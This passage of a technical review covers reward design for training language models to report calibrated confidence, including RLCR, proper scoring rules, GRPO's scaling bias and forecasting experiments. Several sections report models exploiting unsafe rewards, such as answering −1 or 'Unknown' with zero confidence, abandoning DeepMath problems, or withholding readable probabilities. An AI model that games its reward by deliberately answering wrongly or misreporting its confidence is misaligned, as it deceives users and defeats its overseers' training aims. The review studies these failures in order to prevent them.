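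The log score fails this check. Adding it to the correctness reward gives 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If p is 0.5, an honest model's expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with q = 0. The table gives the honest expected reward under each rule. A deliberately wrong answer with q = 0 earns 0 under all of them, so it earns more than honesty wherever an entry is negative.

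| Chance that the best answer is right | Correctness only | Squared error only | RLCR | Weight of 2 | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the log score, the wrong answer earns more whenever p is below about 65%. A smaller weight lowers this limit but can't remove it, because ln q has no lower bound and a right answer with a low enough confidence earns less than a wrong one. So the designer also has to cut off extreme confidences. Tan and colleagues use a weight of about 0.19, which is safe for confidences above 1 in 203.

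### When models exploit an unsafe reward

Damani and colleagues built a guessing game to test whether a model would exploit the loophole in the log score. In each round, one of five options comes up, with fixed but unknown probabilities. The model sees up to five earlier rounds and can either predict the next result or answer −1 with a confidence of 0. When trained with the log score, it answered −1 almost every time, so its accuracy was zero. When trained with RLCR, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

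The results on real questions depend on the data. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards on mathematics problems (Big-Math and DeepMath), on HotpotQA, and on a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed from each question. The table shows the accuracy.

| Reward | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, easy | HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, hard | Ordinary HotpotQA |
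|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Weight of 2 | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness plus log score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |

When paragraphs were missing, a weight of 2 reduced the model's accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this difference, because a wrong answer earns more reward only where p is low. Some of the responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, and on DeepMath the model stopped trying to answer altogether.

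The theory does not explain why a weight of 2 did so little harm on Big-Math, where the model was right on only about a third of the hard questions. Damani and colleagues likewise found no deliberate wrong answers with the log score on HotpotQA, although accuracy was 59.5% instead of 62.1%. They suspect that whether such answers appear depends on the data and the size of the model. A training run that goes well is therefore weak evidence that its reward is safe.

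### RLCR on HotpotQA

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of source text. A third of the questions had both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third had one, and a third had neither. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence, and it earned an extra reward for keeping to this format. They used GRPO with 32 responses per question, but without its division by the standard deviation. They thought this change might help the model learn from badly miscalibrated examples.

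They compared RLCR with several ways of getting a confidence for the RLVR model's answers. The simplest was to ask the model for one, and another was to average the probabilities of the answer's tokens. They also trained a linear formula, called a probe, on the model's internal activations, and two classifiers, each a separate 7-billion-parameter model that predicted whether a solution was right. The first four columns of figures are for 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both necessary paragraphs present, and the last is an average over six other datasets.

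| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| RLVR, asked for its confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| RLVR, probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| RLVR, classifier (cross-entropy) | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
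| RLVR, classifier (squared error) | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21. Its accuracy differed from RLVR's by much less than the margin of error of about three percentage points. But a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always said "62%" would have a Brier score of about 0.235, so most of the improvement, roughly 0.135 out of 0.16, could have come from learning its overall accuracy. The remaining 0.025 or so reflects an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the RLVR model's token probabilities ranked the answers slightly better than RLCR did.

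The model did better when the question itself showed signs of difficulty. On new questions with paragraphs removed as in training, it was right 44.4% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.19, against about 0.25 for a constant confidence, and its AUROC was 0.80. The model can detect that a necessary paragraph is missing and lower its confidence.

RLCR also improved calibration over RLVR with other models, though not equally. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR had an ECE of 0.09, against 0.38 for RLVR. With Qwen3-8B, the ECE was 0.23 against 0.36. In both cases, RLCR's accuracy was within a percentage point of RLVR's.

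In a separate run, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 problems with numerical answers from Big-Math. On three sets of mathematics questions, RLCR had an accuracy of 72.7% and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for RLVR. The separate classifiers also had an ECE of 0.10 and were much better at ranking the answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67, but they need a second large model to read every solution.

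The RLCR model's analyses of its mathematics were vague, so Damani and colleagues trained it to imitate 500 analyses by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, before the reinforcement learning. This warm-up raised the AUROC to 0.78 and lowered the ECE to 0.08, but it also lowered accuracy on five sets of other questions from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so the error accounted for most of the loss.

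### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

After training on HotpotQA, the average ECE of 0.21 on other questions hides large differences between the six sets.

| Questions | RLCR accuracy | ECE with RLVR | ECE with RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
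| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The RLCR model is too confident about obscure facts and not confident enough about common sense, where over 90% of its answers are right. It is best calibrated on trivia, where its accuracy is close to the 62% it reached on HotpotQA. This pattern suggests that it partly carried over the general level of confidence it learned in training. Its average Brier score on the six sets was 0.21. It would have scored 0.17 if it had stated its accuracy on each set as its confidence in every answer, but that would require knowing beforehand how hard each set was.

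Damani and colleagues point out that RLVR's good result on common sense is a coincidence. The model's confidence is always between 85% and 100%, which fits a set where about nine answers in ten are right.

### The written analysis and what the confidence is good for

RLCR uses a different reward from RLVR, and its prompt also asks for a written analysis of the uncertainty. To separate the effects of the reward and the prompt, Damani and colleagues told the trained RLCR model to skip the analysis and told the RLVR model to write one.

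| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per response | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR with analysis | 62.1% | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR without analysis | 61.7% | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLVR with analysis | 62.3% | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLVR without analysis | 63.0% | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The reward improves calibration much more than the analysis does. Without an analysis, the RLCR model is still far better calibrated than the RLVR model with one, and its responses are less than half as long as when it writes one. The experiment removed the analysis only after training, so it does not show how well a model trained without one would do.

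The text of the analysis contains some information about whether the answer is right. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted correctness better from RLCR responses, with the confidence number removed, than from RLVR responses. A classifier with 7 billion parameters did about equally well with either, presumably because it could find a solution's weak points without the analysis.

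A calibrated confidence can also improve the answers. A common technique is to sample several responses to a question, count each as a vote for its answer, and choose the answer with the most votes. Damani and colleagues weighted each vote by the response's stated confidence. Averaged over seven sets of questions, this was more accurate than counting the votes equally, taking the single most confident response, or weighting the votes by the probability the model assigned to its own text.

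However, the confidences are not fully consistent with each other. If a question has only one right answer, the confidences that a model gives to different answers in separate responses should not add up to more than 100%. The RLCR model's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA, but they were often higher on unfamiliar questions.

### Training only the confidence

Fixing the answer before training the confidence also prevents deliberate wrong answers. The model then can't influence p, so any proper score is safe at any weight, including the log score.

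*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) does this with the log score. The model answers a question, then states a confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step. The training algorithm, PPO, adjusts only the confidence step. The method keeps the confidence slightly above 0% and slightly below 100%. The table shows the results on TriviaQA.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
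|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.026 | 0.677 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.533 | 0.148 | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.362 | 0.130 | 0.582 | 0.893 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.321 | 0.092 | 0.562 | 0.865 |

Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in each case, as expected when training does not target the answers. The models also became much better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested the trained Llama-3-8B on medical exam questions, its ECE was 0.115, compared with 0.448 before training. On CommonsenseQA, the ECE stayed at about 0.29, but the AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639.

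Damani and colleagues tried a similar method on HotpotQA, starting from the RLVR model and using the squared error to train only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE fell to 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53, and the Brier score of 0.24 was no better than a constant confidence would have achieved. They suggest that RLVR may have left the model with too little variety in its responses to learn from, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers help each other. The results on TriviaQA show that training the confidence separately can work well from a different starting point, so the comparison does not prove that joint training is better.

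A year earlier, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had used reinforcement learning on stated confidence in *SaySelf*. They sampled several chains of reasoning for each question and turned the inconsistencies between them into written explanations of the model's doubts. They trained a model on these explanations, then used reinforcement learning to calibrate its confidence. They reported that this lowered calibration error while maintaining task performance. Damani and colleagues describe the reward in *SaySelf* as a Brier score with no separate reward for accuracy, which in principle gives the model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. They note that a penalty for moving too far from the starting model can curb this, but the incentive remains.

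### The same reward on harder mathematics

Wu and colleagues arrived at the RLCR reward by averaging over users with different confidence thresholds. They first tried stating a threshold t in the prompt. The model earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so it should have answered only when its chance of being right exceeded t. But its refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and it refused questions even when t was zero and a wrong answer carried no penalty.

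Damani and colleagues also tested a reward that gave a fixed 0.5 for answering "I don't know". Such a reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being correct is above or below 50%. When they then asked the trained model for confidences, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31.

Wu and colleagues had more success when the model wrote down its confidence. They trained Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. They measured calibration with smooth ECE, a version of ECE that does not depend on a choice of bins.

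| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Smooth ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.599 | 0.632 |
| Correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.518 | 0.560 |
| RLCR reward | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.161 | 0.177 |
| Log-score version | 36.4% | 0.854 | 0.179 | 0.174 |
| PPO's value network | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.141 | 0.061 |

Giving the average accuracy as the confidence for every answer would have produced a Brier score of about 0.24, so the RLCR model's 0.161 reflects a large gain in resolution. The HotpotQA result showed no such gain. One possible reason is that a wrong solution to a hard mathematics problem shows more signs of error than a wrong answer to a factual question.

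The last row takes its confidence from the value network, a second network that PPO already trains to predict the reward, so the model doesn't need to write a confidence. With the correctness reward and a squared-error loss, the value network's prediction at the end of a response estimates the chance that the answer is right. On BeyondAIME, this estimate was better calibrated than the written confidence. It transferred less well to obscure facts, where its Brier score was 0.525, compared with 0.341 for the written confidence.

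Wu and colleagues call calibration a transferable skill and note that the model's calibration error on those factual questions was about the same as that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. Their results only partly justify the claim that calibration transfers. Training on mathematics lowered the smooth ECE on the factual questions from 0.821 to 0.459 and raised the AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704. But the model answered only 5.8% of them correctly, so reporting 0% confidence in every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.058.

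### Several answers with a confidence for each

A doctor often needs a list of possible diagnoses, each with its own probability. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to K different answers in one response. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the K confidences, so each squared error has a weight of 1/K, which is within the safe limit.

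Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers and compared it with a model trained with RLCR to give one. They sampled the single-answer model three times to get three answers.

| Test | Right answers out of three: single / several | Accuracy of top answer: single / several | ECE of top answer: single / several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis (DDXPlus) | 0.65 / 0.77 | 55% / 43% | 0.02 / 0.01 |
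| HotpotQA with paragraphs removed | 0.22 / 0.27 | 17% / 19% | 0.13 / 0.31 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.89 / 1.38 | 27% / 48% | 0.53 / 0.37 |

The multi-answer model found more right answers on every test and used far fewer tokens, 510 instead of 1,378 for the diagnoses, but its first diagnosis was right less often. Its calibration on HotpotQA was also much worse, because it made its three confidences add up to 100% even though the right answer was on its list less than 30% of the time. A lower total would have earned a higher reward, but the model could learn this only by trying lower totals during training, and Puri and colleagues found that it did not try them.

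### Confidence in the reasoning, and the cost in accuracy

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model also report a confidence, r, that its reasoning is sound. They subtract a penalty from the RLCR reward. The penalty is a multiple of (q − r)² if the answer is right and a multiple of r² if it is wrong. A model should then have high confidence in an answer only if it also has high confidence in the reasoning behind it.

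The extra penalty means that the honest confidence is no longer the best one to state. Suppose that both multiples equal λ. For any p and q, the best value of r is pq, and the best confidence in the answer is then

q = p / (1 + λp(1 − p))

This is less than p unless the model is certain. With λ = 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right should report 40% confidence. By lowering confidence, the penalty helps if the model would otherwise be overconfident. The best answer to give is still the one most likely to be correct.

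Lee and Lee trained three models on Big-Math and averaged the results over six sets of mathematics questions and six sets of other questions.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLVR | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
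| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B (trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs) | RLVR | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RL-ARC is somewhat better calibrated than RLCR throughout. The table also shows that RLCR can reduce accuracy. It lowered the Llama model's accuracy on mathematics by more than seven percentage points, although calibration and accuracy do not conflict according to the theorem. In other experiments, the difference was under one point (Damani and colleagues) or about three points in RLCR's favour (Wu and colleagues).

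The theorem only describes the best possible policy, and training may not reach it. One possible reason is that RLCR gives little reward for improvement on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected correctness reward. If the stated confidence matches that chance, the expected reward under RLCR rises by only 0.03, from 0.01 to 0.04. Above 50%, RLCR rewards improvement more than the correctness reward does.

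A reward that Tan and colleagues tested fits this explanation. It gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is strictly proper and passes the test for deliberate wrong answers, but it penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. When confidence is reported honestly, raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.016 to the expected reward. On three of the four sets of questions, accuracy was close to that of correctness-only training. On DeepMath, it was 33% on easy problems and 29% on hard ones, compared with 53% and 42% for correctness-only training.

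Tan and colleagues designed this reward as one end of a range, with the correctness reward at the other end and RLCR in between. None of these rewards gives a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose, but they differ in how they penalize confidence that is too high or too low. The trained models' average confidence mostly followed the same order, from too high to slightly too low. A reward's shape can therefore affect what a model learns even when honesty is optimal.

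## How the training algorithm can distort the incentive

A strictly proper reward guarantees only that the honest report has the best expected reward. Training algorithms don't have access to expected rewards, so they adjust the model using the rewards of sampled responses, and some rescale those rewards first. If the rescaling depends on how the event turned out, the average adjustment can move the model away from the honest report.

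GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When a model forecasts an event, the same outcome determines the reward of every response in the group, so the standard deviation has one value if the event happens and another if it doesn't.

### Dividing by the spread

Suppose an event has a 70% probability, and half of the responses in a group predict 70% while the other half predict 80%. The table shows the Brier rewards and the advantage that GRPO assigns to the 80% responses.

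| | Reward for 70% | Reward for 80% | Spread | Advantage of 80%, no division | Advantage of 80%, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1 |
| Event doesn't happen | −0.49 | −0.64 | 0.075 | −0.075 | −1 |
| Average | −0.21 | −0.22 | | −0.005 | 0.4 |

Without the division, the 80% report gains a little when the event happens and loses three times as much when it doesn't, so the honest report does better on average. The division makes the gain and the loss equal, and since the event happens more often than not, the 80% report then does better on average.

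The same thing happens whenever a group's reports are close together. Each outcome pushes the reports by the same amount, up if the event happened and down if it didn't, so they keep rising if p is above 50% and falling if p is below. Scoring by absolute error gives a forecaster the same incentive.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, identified this bias and tested it in two experiments. They compared GRPO with three algorithms that don't divide by the spread of the rewards: a modified version of GRPO, PPO, and RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward.

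The first experiment used synthetic data, so the true probabilities were known. There were 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own randomly chosen rate of "yes" answers. In place of a language model, the experiment used a table that gave, for each category, the chance of stating each whole percentage from 1% to 99%. GRPO drove the stated percentage to 99% in every category with a "yes" rate above half and to 1% in every other category. The other three algorithms learned the rates almost exactly.

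The second experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on results from a CRISPR screen. Biologists had turned down the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and measured how the cells changed. The model had to state the probability that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given feature of the cell. The test covered genes that were not in the training data.

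| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic | AUROC, synthetic | Accuracy, synthetic | ECE, CRISPR | AUROC, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy here counts a report above 50% as a "yes", so it hardly changes when a 70% becomes a 99%. Someone who monitored only accuracy would miss the problem, but it would show up in the Brier score. If the true rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, honest reports score about 0.17 on average, while reports pushed to 1% or 99% score about 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from reporting 50% every time.

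The CRISPR comparison is somewhat unfair to GRPO. For the other algorithms, Bereket and Leskovec tested the version of the model that did best on validation data. They tested GRPO at the same late step to see how it would eventually behave, even though its validation reward had started to fall early in training. Stopping its training sooner might have limited the damage.

PPO's good calibration also bears on a broader claim by Xie, Liu and Yao (2026). In *Know When You're Wrong*, they argue that PPO and GRPO both inherently cause overconfidence, because they keep adding probability to whatever earns slightly more reward. Their argument concerns the probabilities of the model's answer tokens. Concentrating probability on one answer can be harmless when the answer is a written forecast, since a model that is certain to write "70%" is well calibrated if the event happens 70% of the time.

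### The target that GRPO aims for

Bereket and Leskovec used the log score as the reward in both experiments. For the Brier score, they computed the advantages that GRPO would assign but didn't train a model. Those advantages also gave too much credit to reports that were too extreme. They suspected that other strictly proper rules would behave the same way.

Jolliffe and Stephenson's test supports this suspicion. Under every smooth proper rule, the penalty when the event doesn't happen and the penalty when it does have slopes at a report of q whose sizes are in the ratio q to 1 − q. If a group's reports are all close to q, the spreads of its rewards under the two outcomes have about the same ratio, whichever rule produced them.

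Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, give a general formula for any number of possible outcomes. Let pₖ be the true probability of outcome k, and let σₖ be the spread of the group's rewards when outcome k occurs. With the division, the average update moves the model towards the probabilities

p̃ₖ = (pₖ / σₖ) / Σⱼ (pⱼ / σⱼ)

Dividing each outcome's probability by the spread of its rewards, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the target probabilities. In practice, the algorithm adds a tiny constant to each spread to avoid dividing by zero. If p is 0.7 and the spread is 0.1 when the event happens and 0.3 when it doesn't, then 0.7/0.1 = 7 and 0.3/0.3 = 1, so the target is 7/8, or 87.5%, instead of 70%. Only the ratio of the spreads matters, so the group with reports of 70% and 80% has the same target.

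The target moves as the model learns. For reports close to some value m, the formula becomes

p̃ = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − m))

If p is 70% and the reports are near 50%, the two spreads are equal and the target is correctly 70%. Once the reports reach 70%, the target rises to 84%, and once they reach 84%, it rises to 92%. Bereket and Leskovec found the same feedback in the advantages they computed, which were nearly correct when the reports were evenly scattered and became more biased as the reports grew more extreme.

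The formula doesn't always make forecasts more extreme. If the reports for this event start near 25%, the target is 44%, so the reports rise, but towards a value that is too low. With three or more outcomes, the division can also shift probability from one outcome to another. Ye and colleagues prove that the division sharpens a forecast, or leaves it no flatter, if the more likely outcomes have smaller spreads.

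The derivation assumes that the group is very large and that all its responses rely on the same evidence. The second assumption fails in AlphaBet, their forecasting system, because the model searches a news archive before each forecast and different responses find different articles. They therefore tested the division directly by training GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, with and without it, under a Brier reward and under a log reward. The table gives the results after 39 training steps, with Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale.

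| Reward | Division | Brier score | Log score | Unusable forecasts out of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so both runs with the division made the model worse. Under the Brier reward, however, about half of the gap between training with and without the division comes from unusable forecasts, which got the worst possible score of 2. Leaving them out gives scores of roughly 0.71 with the division and 0.67 without it.

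Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only forecasts that were usable in both runs of a pair. The division still made both scores significantly worse, while the share of cases in which the most likely outcome occurred did not differ significantly. Murphy's three terms showed that the division mostly damaged calibration and had little effect on resolution. The model ranked the outcomes about as well as before but stated probabilities that were too extreme.

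An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with the negative squared error as the reward. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. In one response to a question about whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model described the chance as "extremely low, almost zero" and answered 0.000.

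The analysis applies only partly to a model that states confidence in its own answers. If the responses in a group give different answers, some can be right and others wrong, so the group has no shared outcome. If they all give the same answer, the bias is the same as for a forecast.

### Limits and penalties

PPO and GRPO also limit how far one round of updates can change the model, which in principle introduces a bias. This bias was negligible in the synthetic experiment, where the ECE of GRPO without the division was only 0.005 even with an extremely tight limit.

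A more lasting distortion can come from a penalty for departing from the starting model. Designers often add one to keep the model's language from degenerating. If the reward is the negative squared error and β is the weight of the penalty, the best compromise makes the probability of writing q proportional to

(starting probability of q) × exp(−(q − p)² / β)

With β = 0.005, training reduces the probability of a report that is ten points off, relative to the honest report, to about one seventh of its starting value. If the starting model wrote "80%" ten times as often as "70%", it would still write "80%" more often after training, even though 70% was correct. With β = 0.001, the relative probability falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value, so the model would almost never write "80%".

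Turtel and colleagues started with a penalty weight of 0.005, but they regularly replaced the comparison model with the current one, so the penalty slowed the model's change without keeping it close to its starting point. Bereket and Leskovec used a weight of 0.001 in the CRISPR experiment, and Ye and colleagues used no penalty.

Cutting off extreme probabilities can make the log score improper. In AlphaBet's log reward, any probability below 0.1% for the outcome that occurred counts as 0.1%. Ye and colleagues prove that a forecaster who believes an event has a chance of less than 0.1% does better by stating 0%. Stating 0% earns the full reward if the event doesn't happen and no less than the honest report if it does. The incentive to state 0% extends to all events with a chance below about 0.27%. The gain is tiny, so it hardly affects ordinary forecasts, but it removes the reason to report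 a small risk of disaster.

A reward also has to cover responses that contain no readable probability. Turtel and colleagues gave these −1 in training, the same as the worst possible forecast. A milder penalty could encourage a model to leave out the probability. An honest forecast never has an expected reward below −0.25, so a calibrated model would gain nothing by leaving it out if the penalty were −0.25. But a model that predicts 90% when the chance is 50% has an expected reward of −0.41, so it would get a higher reward by giving no readable probability until its forecasts improved.

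Ye and colleagues show that a penalty for bad formatting leaves the best forecast unchanged, provided that some optimal forecaster also formats every response correctly, but the penalty can still interfere with learning. Suppose an event happened, and three responses forecast it at 80%, 60% and 50% while a fourth was unreadable. If the unreadable response gets a reward of −1, the group's mean reward is −0.36, so all three readable forecasts have a positive advantage, including the poor ones. The update then mainly trains the model to write a number. If the algorithm also divides by the spread of the rewards, the unreadable response increases that spread and shrinks the differences between the forecasts' advantages.

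### One outcome as the label

Even without these distortions, a single outcome is a noisy estimate of a probability, and the errors average out only over many events.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, studied this problem in American football. At each play of a National Football League (NFL) game, a model with 7 billion parameters stated the probability that the team with the ball would win. Training failed when the model was rewarded according to who actually won. Singh and colleagues give two reasons: the rewards were very noisy and pulled the model towards whichever result had occurred, and when the model reasoned in writing first, training on the final number made its reasoning incoherent.

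One change to the training replaced the single game result with an empirical win rate, which is how often teams in the same game situation had won in the past. Another stopped the training from changing the reasoning, either by having the model state a number directly or by adjusting only the tokens of the forecast. With direct forecasts, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading model without such training. Adjusting only the forecast tokens preserved reasoning that actually led to the forecast.

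However, the leading model and a conventional estimator based on tabular data had the same Brier score as the trained model. The training produced well-calibrated probabilities, but they were no more accurate than those from existing methods. The market still did slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information from the game that the models lacked.

Changing the target in this way leaves the best report the same. Let f be an observed frequency whose average value is p. The expected squared error of a report q is then

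E[(q − f)²] = (q − p)² + Var(f)

The report does not affect the variance of f, so the best report is still q = p. For a single outcome, f is 0 or 1 and its variance is p(1 − p). If f is the frequency in n independent cases, the variance falls to p(1 − p)/n. The log score can also use a frequency, by weighting the rewards for the two outcomes by f and 1 − f.

Training depends on differences between rewards, and these are also less noisy when the target is a frequency rather than a single outcome. If p is 70%, an honest report's expected lead over a report of 80% reaches two standard errors after about 340 single outcomes, according to the formula for comparing two forecasters. Three or four targets are enough if each is a frequency from 100 cases.

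A stable target also prevents GRPO's division from favouring extreme reports. If f is always the same for a given question, the group's rewards don't depend on a random outcome, so the division can't weight one outcome more than another.

These results assume that the frequency comes from cases with the same probability as the one being forecast. Suppose strong teams win from a certain situation 80% of the time and weak teams 60%. If past games contain equal numbers of both, the frequency is 70%. A model trained on that frequency would learn to predict 70% for every team, even if it could distinguish strong teams from weak ones. Training on single outcomes would eventually lead it to predict 80% and 60%, which would improve its expected Brier score by 0.01. Bereket and Leskovec similarly object that estimating the probabilities first limits the model's chance to learn more precise ones.

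### Why single outcomes can still work

Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, also found that single outcomes were poor training data. Levy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, treating each answer as a probability. If the answer was 60, the program scored the model against 100 60% of the time and against 0 otherwise, so the model would still do best on average by answering 60.

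After 512 examples with random outcomes, the model answered about 65% of the problems correctly. It reached 75% when the program scored it against the real answers, and about 67.5% when the reward covered only the format. Random outcomes were therefore usually worse than no information about the answers.

This result probably overstates the harm done by noise, because Levy had left GRPO's division in place. When the right answer is 60, the division pushes the model towards 100. The runs with real answers did not have this bias. In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that he regretted not removing the division and believes that leaving it in weakens his results for single outcomes.

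Noise alone does not rule out training on single outcomes, since other researchers have done it successfully. Bereket and Leskovec did so in both experiments. Turtel and colleagues improved their models' forecasts of real events this way, as did Ye and colleagues. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) also relied entirely on what later happened.

Levy later switched from market prices to real outcomes, as he describes in *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*. The training worked with a much larger model and tools for finding information. He compares training on outcomes to learning to predict the next token, where each text also shows only one of many possible continuations. If the updates are small enough, the errors average out.

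The amount of independent data may explain much of the difference. Levy used 512 examples, while the synthetic experiment had about 500 outcomes for each category and Turtel and colleagues used at least 10,000 questions. All the plays in an NFL game also share one final result, so a thousand plays from ten games provide only ten independent results.

Repeating the same questions doesn't supply the missing data, because the model can memorise the outcomes. Turtel and colleagues found that a second pass over their questions led to severe overfitting, so they used each question only once, in chronological order.

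Small models have a further difficulty, according to Levy's post, because a large group of their responses will always include a forecast of 0% and a forecast of 100%. One of these gets the highest reward whatever the outcome. Larger models' forecasts vary less, so the comparison is usually between reasonable numbers.

The damage to written reasoning also occurs outside football. *OpenForecaster*, a post about training a forecasting model, warns that on yes-or-no questions wrong reasoning can lead to a correct guess and earn a reward. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, some responses switched between English and Chinese or broke off mid-sentence. They reduced the problem with penalties for gibberish and missing explanations, and the share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% was then 13.1%. They also allowed a bonus for explanation quality, which could distort the forecasts if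 the program that judges quality gives higher scores to confident ones.

Singh and colleagues excluded the reasoning from training, which avoids this problem but also prevents the reasoning from improving. Ye and colleagues trained their model on every token it wrote, including its search queries, and it learned to find more useful articles.

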